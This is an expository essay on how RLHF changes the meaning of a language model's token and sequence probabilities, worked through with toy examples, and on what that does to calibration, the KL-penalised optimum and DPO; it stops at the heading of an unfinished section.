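# How RLHF changes what a language model's sequence probabilities mean, and what this does to calibration

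## How a language model gives a probability to a whole text

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. It generates text by repeatedly drawing a continuation from those probabilities. Training usually has two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, most of it from the web. A model with only this training is called a base model. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made this second phase famous after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. In RLHF, people compare outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer.

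A base model's probability for a text estimates how often that text would occur in the data. RLHF doesn't change how the probability is calculated, but afterwards the probability describes only how likely the model is to write the text. This matters for calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match observed frequencies, and so for anyone who wants to read a model's probabilities as degrees of confidence.

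### Tokens, logits and the chain rule

A tokeniser first cuts text into tokens, each a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. At every position, the network computes a score, called a logit, for each entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities are positive and add up to one. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. If the vocabulary held just two tokens, A and B, and the logit of A were 0.405 higher, then A would be e^0.405 ≈ 1.5 times as likely as B, giving probabilities of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B.

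A whole text gets its probability by multiplication. Write x for the prompt, y for the text that follows, y_t for its token at position t and y_<t for the tokens before that position. The chain rule of probability then gives

p(y | x) = ∏ p(y_t | x, y_<t)

This product is the sequence probability. The rule is exact for every distribution over sequences. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) includes one more factor in the product, the probability of a special symbol that ends the string. The model predicts this symbol like any other token, and including it allows one distribution to cover texts of different lengths.

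From here on, our example is a toy model that can produce four texts. The first token is A or B. A text that starts with A is either A1 or A2, and one that starts with B is either B1 or B2.

| Text | Probability of first token | Probability of second token, given the first | Sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| A2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| B1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| B2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

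The four products add up to one. In a thousand runs, the model would produce A1 and A2 about 300 times each, B1 about 360 times and B2 about 40 times. B1 is the most likely text even though A is the most likely first token, because A's probability is split evenly between A1 and A2.

Sequence probabilities are extremely small in practice. Even a very predictable text of 500 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a sequence probability of about 3 × 10^-151. Practitioners therefore add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves. Lambert's *Course Prereqs*, a refresher on the mathematics of language models, explains that products of many small numbers become too small for a computer to represent, and that sums are easier to differentiate.

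The same string of characters can come from many different token sequences ("token" could be one token, or "tok" and "en"), so the exact probability of the string is the sum of the probabilities of all of them. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) illustrates that, in practice, nearly all of this probability belongs to the standard tokenisation. In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) estimated the full sum for a range of models and datasets. They found that ignoring the alternatives changed the log-likelihood by no more than 0.5% in most cases, with larger gaps for text full of long, complex words. The difference is small enough to ignore here.

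### Log loss and the distribution of the data

Pretraining needs a measure of how good the probabilities are. The standard one is log loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a token at probability 0.9 adds 0.105 to the loss and a token at 0.1 adds 2.303. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the token losses add up to the log loss of the whole text:

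−log p(y | x) = −∑ log p(y_t | x, y_<t)

For B1, the two token losses are 0.9163 and 0.1054. Their sum is 1.0217, which equals −log 0.36, the loss on the whole text. Training a model to predict next tokens therefore also trains the probabilities it gives to whole texts, although it never has to write one during pretraining.

Suppose the four texts occur in the data with exactly the frequencies in the table. A model that reproduces these frequencies has an average log loss of 1.219. That is the entropy of the data, the loss that remains because the texts really do vary. A model that gives every text 0.25 averages 1.386. A model that bets on the commonest text, with 0.70 on B1 and 0.10 on each of the others, does worse still at 1.602. The excess over 1.219 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model, also called forward KL:

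KL(data ‖ model) = ∑ p_data(y) · log [p_data(y) / p_model(y)]

average log loss = entropy of the data + KL(data ‖ model)

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The entropy of the data does not depend on the model, so any change to the model that lowers the log loss lowers the forward KL by the same amount. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the short proof for distributions over whole sequences.

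Forward KL averages over the data, so a text that occurs in the data but has almost no probability under the model adds a lot to the loss. At a probability of 0.0001, each occurrence of B2 would add 9.2. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, therefore treat log loss as a measure of coverage. A model can keep its log loss low only if it gives enough probability to everything people write, including rare and clumsy texts.

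Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, meaning a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. For a yes-or-no event with true probability q and a forecast v, the expected log loss is −q log v − (1−q) log(1−v). Its slope is −q/v + (1−q)/(1−v), which is zero only at v = q. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) calls a loss strictly proper when, as here, the true probability is its only minimiser. Many reasonable-looking scores are not proper, including the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. If an event has probability 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected error of 0.42 and a forecast of 1 has an expected error of 0.30, so this score favours exaggeration.

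An ideal pretrained model, one with the lowest possible expected log loss, therefore gives every next token its true conditional probability. By the chain rule, it also gives every whole text its true probability. "True" here means the probability in the population that the training texts came from. A model that fit the finite training set perfectly would only reproduce the texts in that set.

Real models fall short of this for several reasons, one of which is limited capacity. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) splits the log loss into an irreducible part, the entropy of the next token given its context, and a reducible part, the average KL divergence between the true next-token probabilities and the model's. In the public model families fitted in the paper, the reducible part shrinks as a power of model size, with exponents between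 0.19 and 0.31. By that fit, ten times as many parameters remove between a third and a half of the reducible part, but it never reaches zero.

Training data also contain too few examples of the many rare words and subjects in human language. Cao and colleagues point out that enlarging a training set always adds new items that occur only once, about which a model can learn little. Small errors compound when the model writes, since each token it produces becomes part of the context for the next. If a model had a one per cent chance of an error at each step, fewer than one in a hundred of its 500-token texts would be free of errors, even though its loss on each token looked excellent.

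### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the events they forecast at 70% happen 70% of the time. They can be calibrated without knowing the true probability of each event. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines calibration for a classifier that attaches a confidence to each answer. Among all answers with confidence p, a share p should be correct, for every p between 0 and 1. The paper found that the image classifiers of the time were overconfident.

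No finite sample can test this for every value of p, so researchers sort forecasts into bins and compare each bin's average forecast with the frequency they observe. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the forecasts:

ECE = ∑ (n_m / n) · |observed frequency in bin m − average forecast in bin m|

Here n_m is the number of forecasts in bin m and n the total. An invented set of 100 forecasts shows the calculation.

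| Average forecast | Number of forecasts | Came true | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.08. On average, the forecasts differ from the observed frequencies by eight percentage points, and every error here is an overestimate.

A forecaster can have a low ECE without being informative. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of a model that ignores the context and always predicts each token at its overall frequency in the language. This model is perfectly calibrated but useless for writing. ECE can also change sharply when the forecasts barely change. If half of a set of events happen and a forecaster gives every event a probability of 0.5, the ECE is zero. If the forecaster instead gives 0.49 to the events that happen and 0.51 to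 those that do not, with a bin boundary at 0.5, the ECE rises to 0.51. Published ECE figures therefore depend somewhat on the binning, and small differences between them deserve little weight.

Training on a proper scoring rule does not guarantee calibration, because real models never reach the true distribution. Błasiok and colleagues show that even logistic regression, a simple classifier that minimises log loss, can be badly miscalibrated when its restricted form does not suit the data. They also show that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its outputs (replacing every 0.7 with 0.6, say) would lower its expected loss. If a model assigns a probability of 0.7 where the true frequency is 0.6, this relabelling lowers its average log loss on those cases from 0.696 to 0.673. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*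 that pretraining should remove such errors, because a large network can learn a correction this simple. They present this as a plausibility argument about what training finds.

Evidence suggests that language models' next-token probabilities are well calibrated on ordinary text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried to recalibrate 45 public model checkpoints and reduced log loss by less than 0.34%. Extending calibration to whole answers requires further definitions, and there are several.

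### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A model that predicts web text well is not necessarily a good assistant. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of the question "What is the capital of France?", which a base model may well continue with further questions about Germany and Italy. That is a reasonable prediction, because lists of questions are common on the web. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives a stronger example. If half of all people believe some misconception, developers want a model to contain information about it but not to assert it in half of its answers, which is roughly what a calibrated imitation of human writing would do.

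*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 whose training procedure became the standard remedy. The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good responses, around ten thousand for InstructGPT, and continue training the base model on them. The loss is the same log loss as in pretraining, but computed only on the response tokens. The model's probabilities are therefore still forecasts at this stage, though of a much narrower body of text.

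Next come the preferences. The fine-tuned model writes two or more responses to the same prompt, and a person marks which one is better. From many such pairs developers train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt and a response. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of a person preferring response y_w to response y_l depends only on the difference in reward:

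P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

If two texts have equal rewards, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 50%. If the first text's reward is higher by one, the probability is 73%, and if it is higher by two, 88%. Training minimises the log loss of these predictions, so the reward model learns to predict the probability that people will choose one text over another. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt leaves these predictions unchanged, so a reward has no fixed zero and is not a probability.

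In the last stage the language model becomes what reinforcement learning calls a policy, a rule for choosing outputs. It writes responses to a fresh set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each complete response, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the network so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Reward alone would be a dangerous guide. The reward model has seen only a limited range of text, and a policy that strays outside this range can find outputs that score well and read badly, a failure known as over-optimisation. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model as a reference model and subtract a KL penalty for moving away from it:

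maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

The coefficient β sets how much reward the policy loses for moving away from the reference. For each output the policy produces, training software estimates the divergence as the log of the sequence's probability under the policy minus the log of its probability under the reference. If the reference gives B2 a probability of 0.04 and the policy has raised it to 0.40, this difference is 2.30, so with β = 0.1 the penalty lowers the reward by 0.23 each time the policy produces B2. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty helps to preserve variety and to stop the policy from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

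The two distributions in the KL term are in the opposite order from pretraining, so the average is over texts the policy generates rather than texts from the data. At this stage, the objective does not include human text as a prediction target, and no term in it compares the policy's probabilities with observed frequencies.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches for the same objective without a separate reward model and without generating text during training. The objective has a known optimal distribution, and from its formula one can work backwards: up to a constant for each prompt, the reward of a response equals β times the log ratio of its probability under the optimal policy to its probability under the reference. The constant cancels whenever two responses to the same prompt meet. One can therefore put the log ratios straight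 into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the language model on the preference pairs:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. In experiments with models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF with a reinforcement learning algorithm on sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue. DPO's loss is a log loss, again on the choice between two responses, and it uses sequence probabilities only as ratios to those of the reference model.

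Much of today's reinforcement learning uses no human preferences. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a program that must pass tests, code can check the output and return a reward of one or zero. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an openly documented family of post-trained models, named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and added it as a final stage after supervised fine-tuning and preference training. This reward checks the result directly, whereas a learned reward model estimates, sometimes wrongly, what people would like. A checker can still miss errors, and it works only for tasks with checkable answers, so it can't assess tone or tact.

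Lambert says in *Lecture 10* that checkable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation, so many reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty to let training move further from its starting point. GLM-5 was trained without it, and the recipes for Kimi K2 through K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model. Other recipes mix the two kinds of reward. For example, the final training stage of DeepSeek R1, the model that popularised verifiable rewards in 2025, combined checkable problems with reward models for general preferences. A released assistant has therefore usually gone through several kinds of post-training, and comparing it with its base model measures their joint effect unless someone has tested the stages one at a time.

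## What RLHF breaks and what it leaves intact

Whether RLHF destroys the "product-of-probabilities property" of language models depends on which of three versions is meant. The weakest is that the token probabilities multiply to the chance that the model writes the text, and RLHF cannot break this. A stronger version is that the product estimates how often the text occurs in the data, which RLHF no longer aims for. The strongest is that the probability of an answer expresses how likely the answer is to be right, which was never guaranteed, even in a base model. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, draw a related distinction and argue that much published work on calibration overlooks it.

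### Emission

RLHF changes the logits, but softmax still turns them into token probabilities. The chain rule holds for any token probabilities, so their product is still the chance that the model writes the text.

Suppose that RLHF with a reward favouring B1 turned the toy model into this policy:

| Text | Probability of first token | Probability of second token, given the first | Sequence probability | Frequency in the data |
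|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.10 | 0.500 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| A2 | 0.10 | 0.500 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| B1 | 0.90 | 0.944 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| B2 | 0.90 | 0.056 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

In a thousand runs, the policy would write B1 about 850 times, which matches the product of its token probabilities. If a user changes the temperature or discards unlikely tokens, the product of the altered token probabilities gives the exact probability of a sequence under the new settings.

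With any next-token model, the probabilities of all finite texts can add up to less than 1, because some runs may never end. For example, if the chance of ending at step t were 1/(t+1)², half of all runs would never end, and the probabilities of all finite texts would add up to 0.5. The product of a text's next-token probabilities would still be the correct chance of writing that text. According to Du and colleagues, whose work Wagner and Abend cite, common language models do not have this problem.

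### Frequency

Pretraining aims to match the frequencies in the last column of the table. The policy's average log loss on the data is 1.976, against 1.219 for a model that matches those frequencies. It forecasts human text worse than a model that gives each of the four texts a probability of 0.25. This isn't an error under the RLHF objective. Where responses to a prompt earn equal reward, the KL penalty favours keeping the reference model's probabilities, so some of that model's forecasts can survive.

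At the optimum of the KL-penalised RLHF objective, a response's probability depends on both its reward and its probability under the reference model. A higher probability therefore doesn't always mean a better response, although fine-tuned models' probabilities are popularly described as measuring "goodness". The reward depends on the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference, as in the derivation of DPO. Suppose that B1's probability rises from 0.36 to 0.45, and B2's from 0.04 to 0.20. B1 is still more than twice as likely as B2, but B2 has the higher reward, by β · log 4 (0.139 if β is 0.1), because its probability has grown fivefold and B1's by only a quarter. The "goodness" description doesn't fit supervised fine-tuning either, after which the probabilities are still forecasts of text.

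Token probabilities are even harder to interpret as a measure of quality than sequence probabilities, because a token's probability is the total probability of all the continuations that begin with it. A token that opens ten acceptable sentences can be more probable than one that opens a single excellent sentence.

*no really it predicts next tokens*, a LessWrong post, leans the other way and doubts that fine-tuning creates a new agent that the base model couldn't already have simulated. That may describe the network's internals well, but it doesn't restore the frequency property. Even if the assistant is a character the base model could have imitated, RLHF never compares the policy's probabilities with a body of text by that character.

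### Correctness

A base model predicts text, and the most frequent text is not always true. In an example from Wagner and Abend, a model that matched the spread of opinion in an American survey would tell roughly one user in ten that the Earth is flat.

Text can also be misleading when every statement in it is true. Language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow. Numbers in text follow conventions too. If people round their stated probabilities to the nearest 10%, a model that imitates their writing well will do the same, and will reproduce any overconfidence in their estimates.

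A separate difficulty is that an answer's probability is split among its possible wordings. Suppose a model gives probability 0.3 each to "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris", and 0.1 to "Lyon". Then 90% of the model's answers name Paris, although no single text has a probability above 0.3. The probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that express it.

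Wagner and Abend show that a good forecast of text is also a good forecast of the truth if the writers have seen the outcome and always report it faithfully. Exam papers with answer keys come close to meeting this condition. The letter after "Answer:" is usually the right one, so a model's 70% probability that "B" comes next is also about a 70% probability that B is correct. This plausibly explains why base models can give calibrated answers to multiple-choice questions, even though people are often poorly calibrated and the training objective does not directly reward truth.

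Calibration also depends on the choice of questions. A forecaster who gives a probability of 0.8 to each of 100 statements, 80 of which are true, is well calibrated on the full set, but would be 80% confident and always wrong on a test containing only the 20 false ones. A benchmark that deliberately collects common misconceptions selects questions in a similar way, so a bad result on it does not establish that a model is miscalibrated in general.

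### A biased coin

Wagner and Abend separate three tasks for language models. In source distribution estimation, the model should reproduce the distribution that its training samples came from. In target distribution estimation, it should use those samples to estimate a different distribution, such as that of events in the world. In response prediction, it should give a single output for each input, and that output is scored, for example by whether it is correct.

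Their example is a coin that lands heads more often than tails. Suppose the probability of heads is 0.7, and people who watch the coin write down every head but only half of the tails. Heads then make up 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.15), or 82%, of the written reports.

| Task | What an ideal model matches | Probability of "heads" |
|---|---|---|
| Source distribution estimation | The written reports | 0.82 |
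| Target distribution estimation | The coin | 0.70 |
| Response prediction | The answer most likely to be right | 1.00 |

The last row follows from the arithmetic of guessing. A model that guesses heads with probability g is right with probability

0.7g + 0.3(1 − g) = 0.3 + 0.4g

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and a model guesses heads with probability g. The model's expected accuracy rises steadily with g, reaching 0.70 at g = 1. If it guesses heads 70% of the time, to match the coin, it is right in only 58% of cases. Log loss instead favours the forecast that matches the coin, with an average loss of 0.611 for a forecast of 0.7 and 1.389 for a forecast of 0.99.

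An ideal predictor would also answer heads every time if the coin's bias were only 0.51, so its probability of 1.00 contains no information about how lopsided the coin is. The model may still have that information. If asked for the chance of heads as a percentage, it could write "70%" every time. The text "70%" would then have a sequence probability of 1 and state a probability of 0.7. Wagner and Abend note that estimating a distribution can be a prediction task in which each possible answer is a whole distribution.

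Prompts can push a base model in the same direction as RLHF. In Wagner and Abend's analysis, a text comes from a writer who has some way of answering, f, and the prompt gives evidence about which:

p(f | prompt) ∝ p(f) · p(prompt | f)

Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time. Half of the writers who might continue a prompt watched it and report the result faithfully, and the other half are guessing and always choose heads. The ideal model gives heads a probability of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.85. If the prompt includes a few examples of guesses that raise the guessers' share to 90%, the probability rises to 0.97. Some of the narrowness in models' answers to questions, often called mode collapse, may therefore reflect how people answer questions in the training data. Supervised fine-tuning directly trains the conditional probability on the left side of the equation, while RLHF changes the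 prior p(f).

The same reasoning applies to grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", a base model should give "are" a probability that roughly matches how often people write it there. If a prompt instead quotes the phrase and asks which word is most likely to come next, the best answer is "are" every time. Wagner and Abend criticise studies that expect equal probabilities from both prompts and treat the difference as a defect of the model.

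Their argument is strongest where one answer is clearly best and the score depends only on accuracy. However, it describes an ideal writer, and they acknowledge that real people add randomness to their guesses even when this makes the guesses less accurate. A base model trained on real guesses should reproduce some of that randomness.

### Should the answers themselves be calibrated?

When OpenAI reported in 2023 that post-training had made GPT-4's answer probabilities less calibrated, some readers concluded that RLHF had taught the model to lie. But the test used the probabilities of the answers themselves. Nobody had asked the model to state its confidence. The case for a harmless explanation has four steps:

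1. If an assistant is 80% sure of A and 20% sure of B, the helpful reply is always A, or "probably A". Replying B a fifth of the time would help nobody.
2. People who compare responses prefer the helpful reply, so RLHF rewards it.
3. A model that maximises this reward puts all its probability on A.
4. A calibration plot treats that probability as 100% confidence, although such answers are right only 80% of the time.

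On this account, the probability of saying yes and the probability that yes is true are different quantities for most agents, and a base model is unusual because the two are close.

The opposing view is that a bare yes-or-no question leaves no room for tact, hedging or style, so the best answer is the true one and a good reward should depend only on factual accuracy. If the reward were equivalent to a proper scoring rule on factual questions, and training covered enough of them, the model's probability of answering "yes" would match its confidence that "yes" is correct. A gap between the two would then indicate a fault in the reward or in how the question was asked. It would also mean that developers could no longer rely on training to push the model's token probabilities towards calibration.

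The conditional claim in this reply is right, but a reward can be purely factual without being a proper score. Let g be the probability that the model answers yes, and let R_yes and R_no be the expected rewards for the two answers. If the reward depends only on the answer given and on the truth, then

expected reward = g · R_yes + (1 − g) · R_no

This is linear in g, so its maximum is at 0 or 1 unless the two rewards are equal, in which case every g does equally well. No reward of this form can make 0.7 the single best g when yes is true with probability 0.7. Log loss can, because it scores the probability the model gave to the truth, whereas an ordinary reward scores only the answer the model wrote. The KL penalty makes the objective curved and can move the best g away from 0 and 1, but the best g then depends on β and the reference model as well as on the evidence.

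Developers who want the probability a model assigns to an answer to serve as a forecast have to reward it as a forecast. They can also ask the model to state a probability v that its answer is correct, and score that. If the true probability is 0.7 and the penalty is squared error, the expected penalty is 0.7(1 − v)² + 0.3v². This is lowest when the model states the true probability: it is 0.21 at v = 0.7, compared with 0.30 at v = 1.

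The harmless explanation also has weaknesses. Its second step assumes that raters reward the answer most likely to be right, but they may also reward an answer for sounding sure. Nothing ensures that a reward model trained on their choices weighs confidence against accuracy correctly, so the calibration of stated probabilities could get worse too. GPT-4's answer probabilities also did not all go to zero or one after post-training. The argument describes the behavior that would maximize reward, and actual training may stop well short of that.

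Wagner and Abend favor the harmless explanation. They consider two models that give the same date of birth for an economist, one without hedging and the other with "I think" and "I'm not sure". If accuracy is the goal, both models should give that date every time they are asked, unless they have a better candidate, and express any doubt in the wording. Wagner and Abend are therefore not surprised that instruction tuning worsens the calibration of answer probabilities.

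Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, take the opposite position on prompts that imply definite odds. They argue that if a text mentions a fair coin, a model should give heads and tails equal probability, and if it mentions a roll of two dice, the model should give each outcome a probability proportional to its chance. Even the best models they tested did poorly. GPT-4o-mini often picked the first of two options in the prompt whatever the odds, and Llama-3.1-8B picked the second.

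Response prediction justifies only part of this behavior. A predictor can reasonably put all its probability on the more likely option, and with a fair coin any split is as good as another. But picking the first option when the second is more likely is a mistake even for a response predictor. If the task is to simulate a coin in a game or a story, the user wants varied outcomes, so the standard Lovering and colleagues propose is the right one.

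### Stated probabilities of compound events

Stated probabilities can also fail to fit together. Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested this with GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of Llama 2. They used 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics, such as a rainy day and a cold day. In separate prompts, they asked for the probability of each event, of both, of either, and of each one without the other. They then combined the replies in sums that must equal zero if the replies are coherent, including these two:

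P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

The models violated such identities systematically. Sums with equal numbers of positive and negative terms came out near zero, and sums with more positive terms came out too high. Human judgments show the same pattern. Larger models and models at temperature 0 were more coherent, but none was fully coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths suggest that each judgment is pulled towards 0.5, as if the model combined a small sample of evidence with a cautious prior. Suppose each stated probability is 0.1 plus 0.8 times a coherent underlying probability. Underlying values of 0.3 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.1 for both and 0.5 for either then become stated values of 0.34, 0.34, 0.18 and 0.50. The first sum is still zero (0.34 + 0.34 − 0.18 − 0.50) because the shifts cancel. In the second sum, the underlying 0.2 for B without A becomes 0.26,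 so the total is 0.34 + 0.26 − 0.50 = 0.10.

The experiment did not elicit conditional probabilities, so it did not test whether stated probabilities multiply correctly. The same pull would also disrupt products. The underlying probability of B given A is 0.1/0.3, or 0.333, and the pull would change it to 0.367. Multiplying this by the stated 0.34 for A gives 0.125, but the stated probability of A and B together would be 0.18.

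A model's written probability estimates can be inconsistent even when its token probabilities obey the chain rule. When a model replies "0.18", the rule governs the probability of writing those characters after that prompt. It doesn't connect the number they express with a number the model writes in another conversation. Zhu and Griffiths attribute the pattern of inconsistencies to next-token training, and they did not compare models before and after RLHF, so their results give no reason to blame RLHF for it.

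### What it means for a sequence to be calibrated

The definition of calibration for single forecasts is hard to apply to whole texts. One would have to collect texts to which a model assigns the same probability and check how often each occurs, but a page of text is so improbable that nobody would ever see it recur. Researchers have therefore defined calibration for sequences in other ways.

Semantic calibration groups texts by meaning. If 70 of 100 sampled answers to a question mean "Paris", in any wording, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. Across all questions where the most common meaning has a 70% share, that meaning should be right 70% of the time. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues study this sense of calibration, which is a version of the correctness property.

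Cao, Valiant and Liang study entropy calibration, which compares a model's average log loss on human texts with its entropy, or average log loss on texts it generates. In the toy example, the ideal base model has 1.219 for both. The policy has an entropy of 0.588 and a log loss of 1.976 on human texts, so it predicts its own texts far better than it predicts those. Equal values don't prove that a model is accurate, because a model that gives each of the four texts a probability of 0.25 has 1.386 for both, however often each text occurs in the data.

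"Sequence likelihood calibration" is a training method that takes several outputs for the same prompt, ranks them by quality and adjusts the model until better outputs have higher sequence probabilities. The method requires only that the order be correct, as when the better of two summaries has a probability of 0.002 and the worse one 0.001. Neither number has to match a frequency, so a model can rank outputs correctly and still be badly calibrated in both of the other senses.

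## The distribution over outputs that RLHF aims at

The target distribution of a training objective is the distribution over whole texts that a model would have if it optimised the objective perfectly. In pretraining, this is the distribution of the data. In RLHF, a short formula gives it exactly in terms of the reward, the reference model and the size of the KL penalty.

### Reward without a penalty

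Suppose that a reward model gives A1 in the toy model a reward of 0.139 and the other three texts zero. Without a KL penalty, training maximises the average reward:

∑ π(y) · r(y) = 0.139 · π(A1)

This grows until π(A1) reaches 1, so the best policy always writes A1. The size of A1's lead makes no difference, and a reward of 0.001 would give the same result. If several texts tie for the highest reward, the best policies write only those texts, in any proportion.

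Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They argue that better training would not prevent it, because the optimal model would still write only the top-scoring text even if the policy explored every possible text and the reward captured human preferences perfectly. In their view, the mistake is to treat a language model as a policy, which only has to choose the best action, when it is also a generative model that should capture a varied range of texts.

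They concede that for some tasks, such as translation, a user may want only the best output. But they argue that the full distribution is useful even then, because it measures the model's uncertainty and because the single most likely output is often poor.

### The optimum with a KL penalty

For one prompt, the objective with the penalty is

J(π) = ∑ π(y) · [ r(y) − β log (π(y) / π_ref(y)) ]

To find the optimum, multiply each text's reference probability by exp(r(y)/β), then divide by the total so that the results add up to one:

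π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = ∑ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z. If we put this in place of r(y) in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel and leave

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is lowest only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. Tan and Hong (2025) point out in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* that this follows from the objective alone, whichever algorithm developers use.

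Let the original toy model be the reference. With β = 0.1, the factor exp(r/β) is 4 for A1 and 1 for the other texts.

| Text | Reference probability | exp(r/β) | Product | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.30 | 4 | 1.20 | 0.632 |
| A2 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.158 |
| B1 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.189 |
| B2 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.021 |
| Total | 1.00 | | Z = 1.90 | 1.000 |

The target has an average reward of 0.088 and a KL divergence of 0.234 from the reference, so its score on the objective is 0.088 − 0.1 × 0.234 = 0.064. A policy that always wrote A1 would get a higher average reward, 0.139, but its divergence of 1.204 would reduce its score to 0.018. The reference model scores zero.

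The rewards of A2, B1 and B2 did not change, but all three lose probability, only because we divide by Z. They keep their proportions to one another, so B1 is still nine times as likely as B2.

With the same rewards, a different β gives a very different target:

| β | exp(r/β) for A1 | Target probability of A1 | Probability of first token A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 0.330 | 0.617 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.632 | 0.789 |
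| 0.05 | 16 | 0.873 | 0.927 |
| 0.02 | 1,024 | 0.998 | 0.999 |

A large β keeps the target close to the reference model, and a small one brings it close to pure reward maximisation.

### The same optimum, token by token

A language model writes one token at a time, so the target over whole texts has to correspond to some set of next-token probabilities. To find them, define the value V of a token as the average of exp(r/β) over all the texts that could follow from it, with each continuation weighted by its probability under the reference model. The target probability of the next token is then

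π*(y_t | x, y_<t) = π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) · V(y_t) / ∑ π_ref(y′ | x, y_<t) · V(y′)

where the sum runs over every possible next token y′. In other words, each token's reference probability is multiplied by its value, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, derive this by adding up the target probabilities of all the texts that share an opening.

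In the toy model, half of the texts that start with A have a factor of 4 and half have a factor of 1, so V(A) = 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. Both texts that start with B have a factor of 1, so V(B) = 1. The first token's probabilities become

A: 0.6 × 2.5 / 1.9 = 0.789

B: 0.4 × 1 / 1.9 = 0.211

After A, the probability of choosing A1 rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 4 / 2.5 = 0.8. After B, the probabilities of B1 and B2 stay at 0.9 and 0.1 because their rewards are equal.

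By the chain rule, the probability of A1 is 0.789 × 0.8 = 0.632, the same as in the table. This works for texts of any length because each token's value appears once as a multiplier and once in the next step's divisor. The intermediate values cancel, leaving the reference probability of the text times exp(r/β), divided by Z.

Before RLHF, the first token's probability measured how often texts begin with A. It now also depends on how good those texts are, even though the reward model never scores the token itself. A's original logit lead of 0.405 grows by log 2.5, or 0.916.

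Because V averages exponentials, one excellent continuation can outweigh many mediocre ones. Suppose a token leads to a good text 1% of the time, and that text has a factor of 22,000. The token's value is about 221, so its odds relative to a token with a value of 1 rise 221-fold. At the optimum, a token can therefore have a high probability because of a single continuation that the reference model would seldom have written.

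### A Bayesian reading

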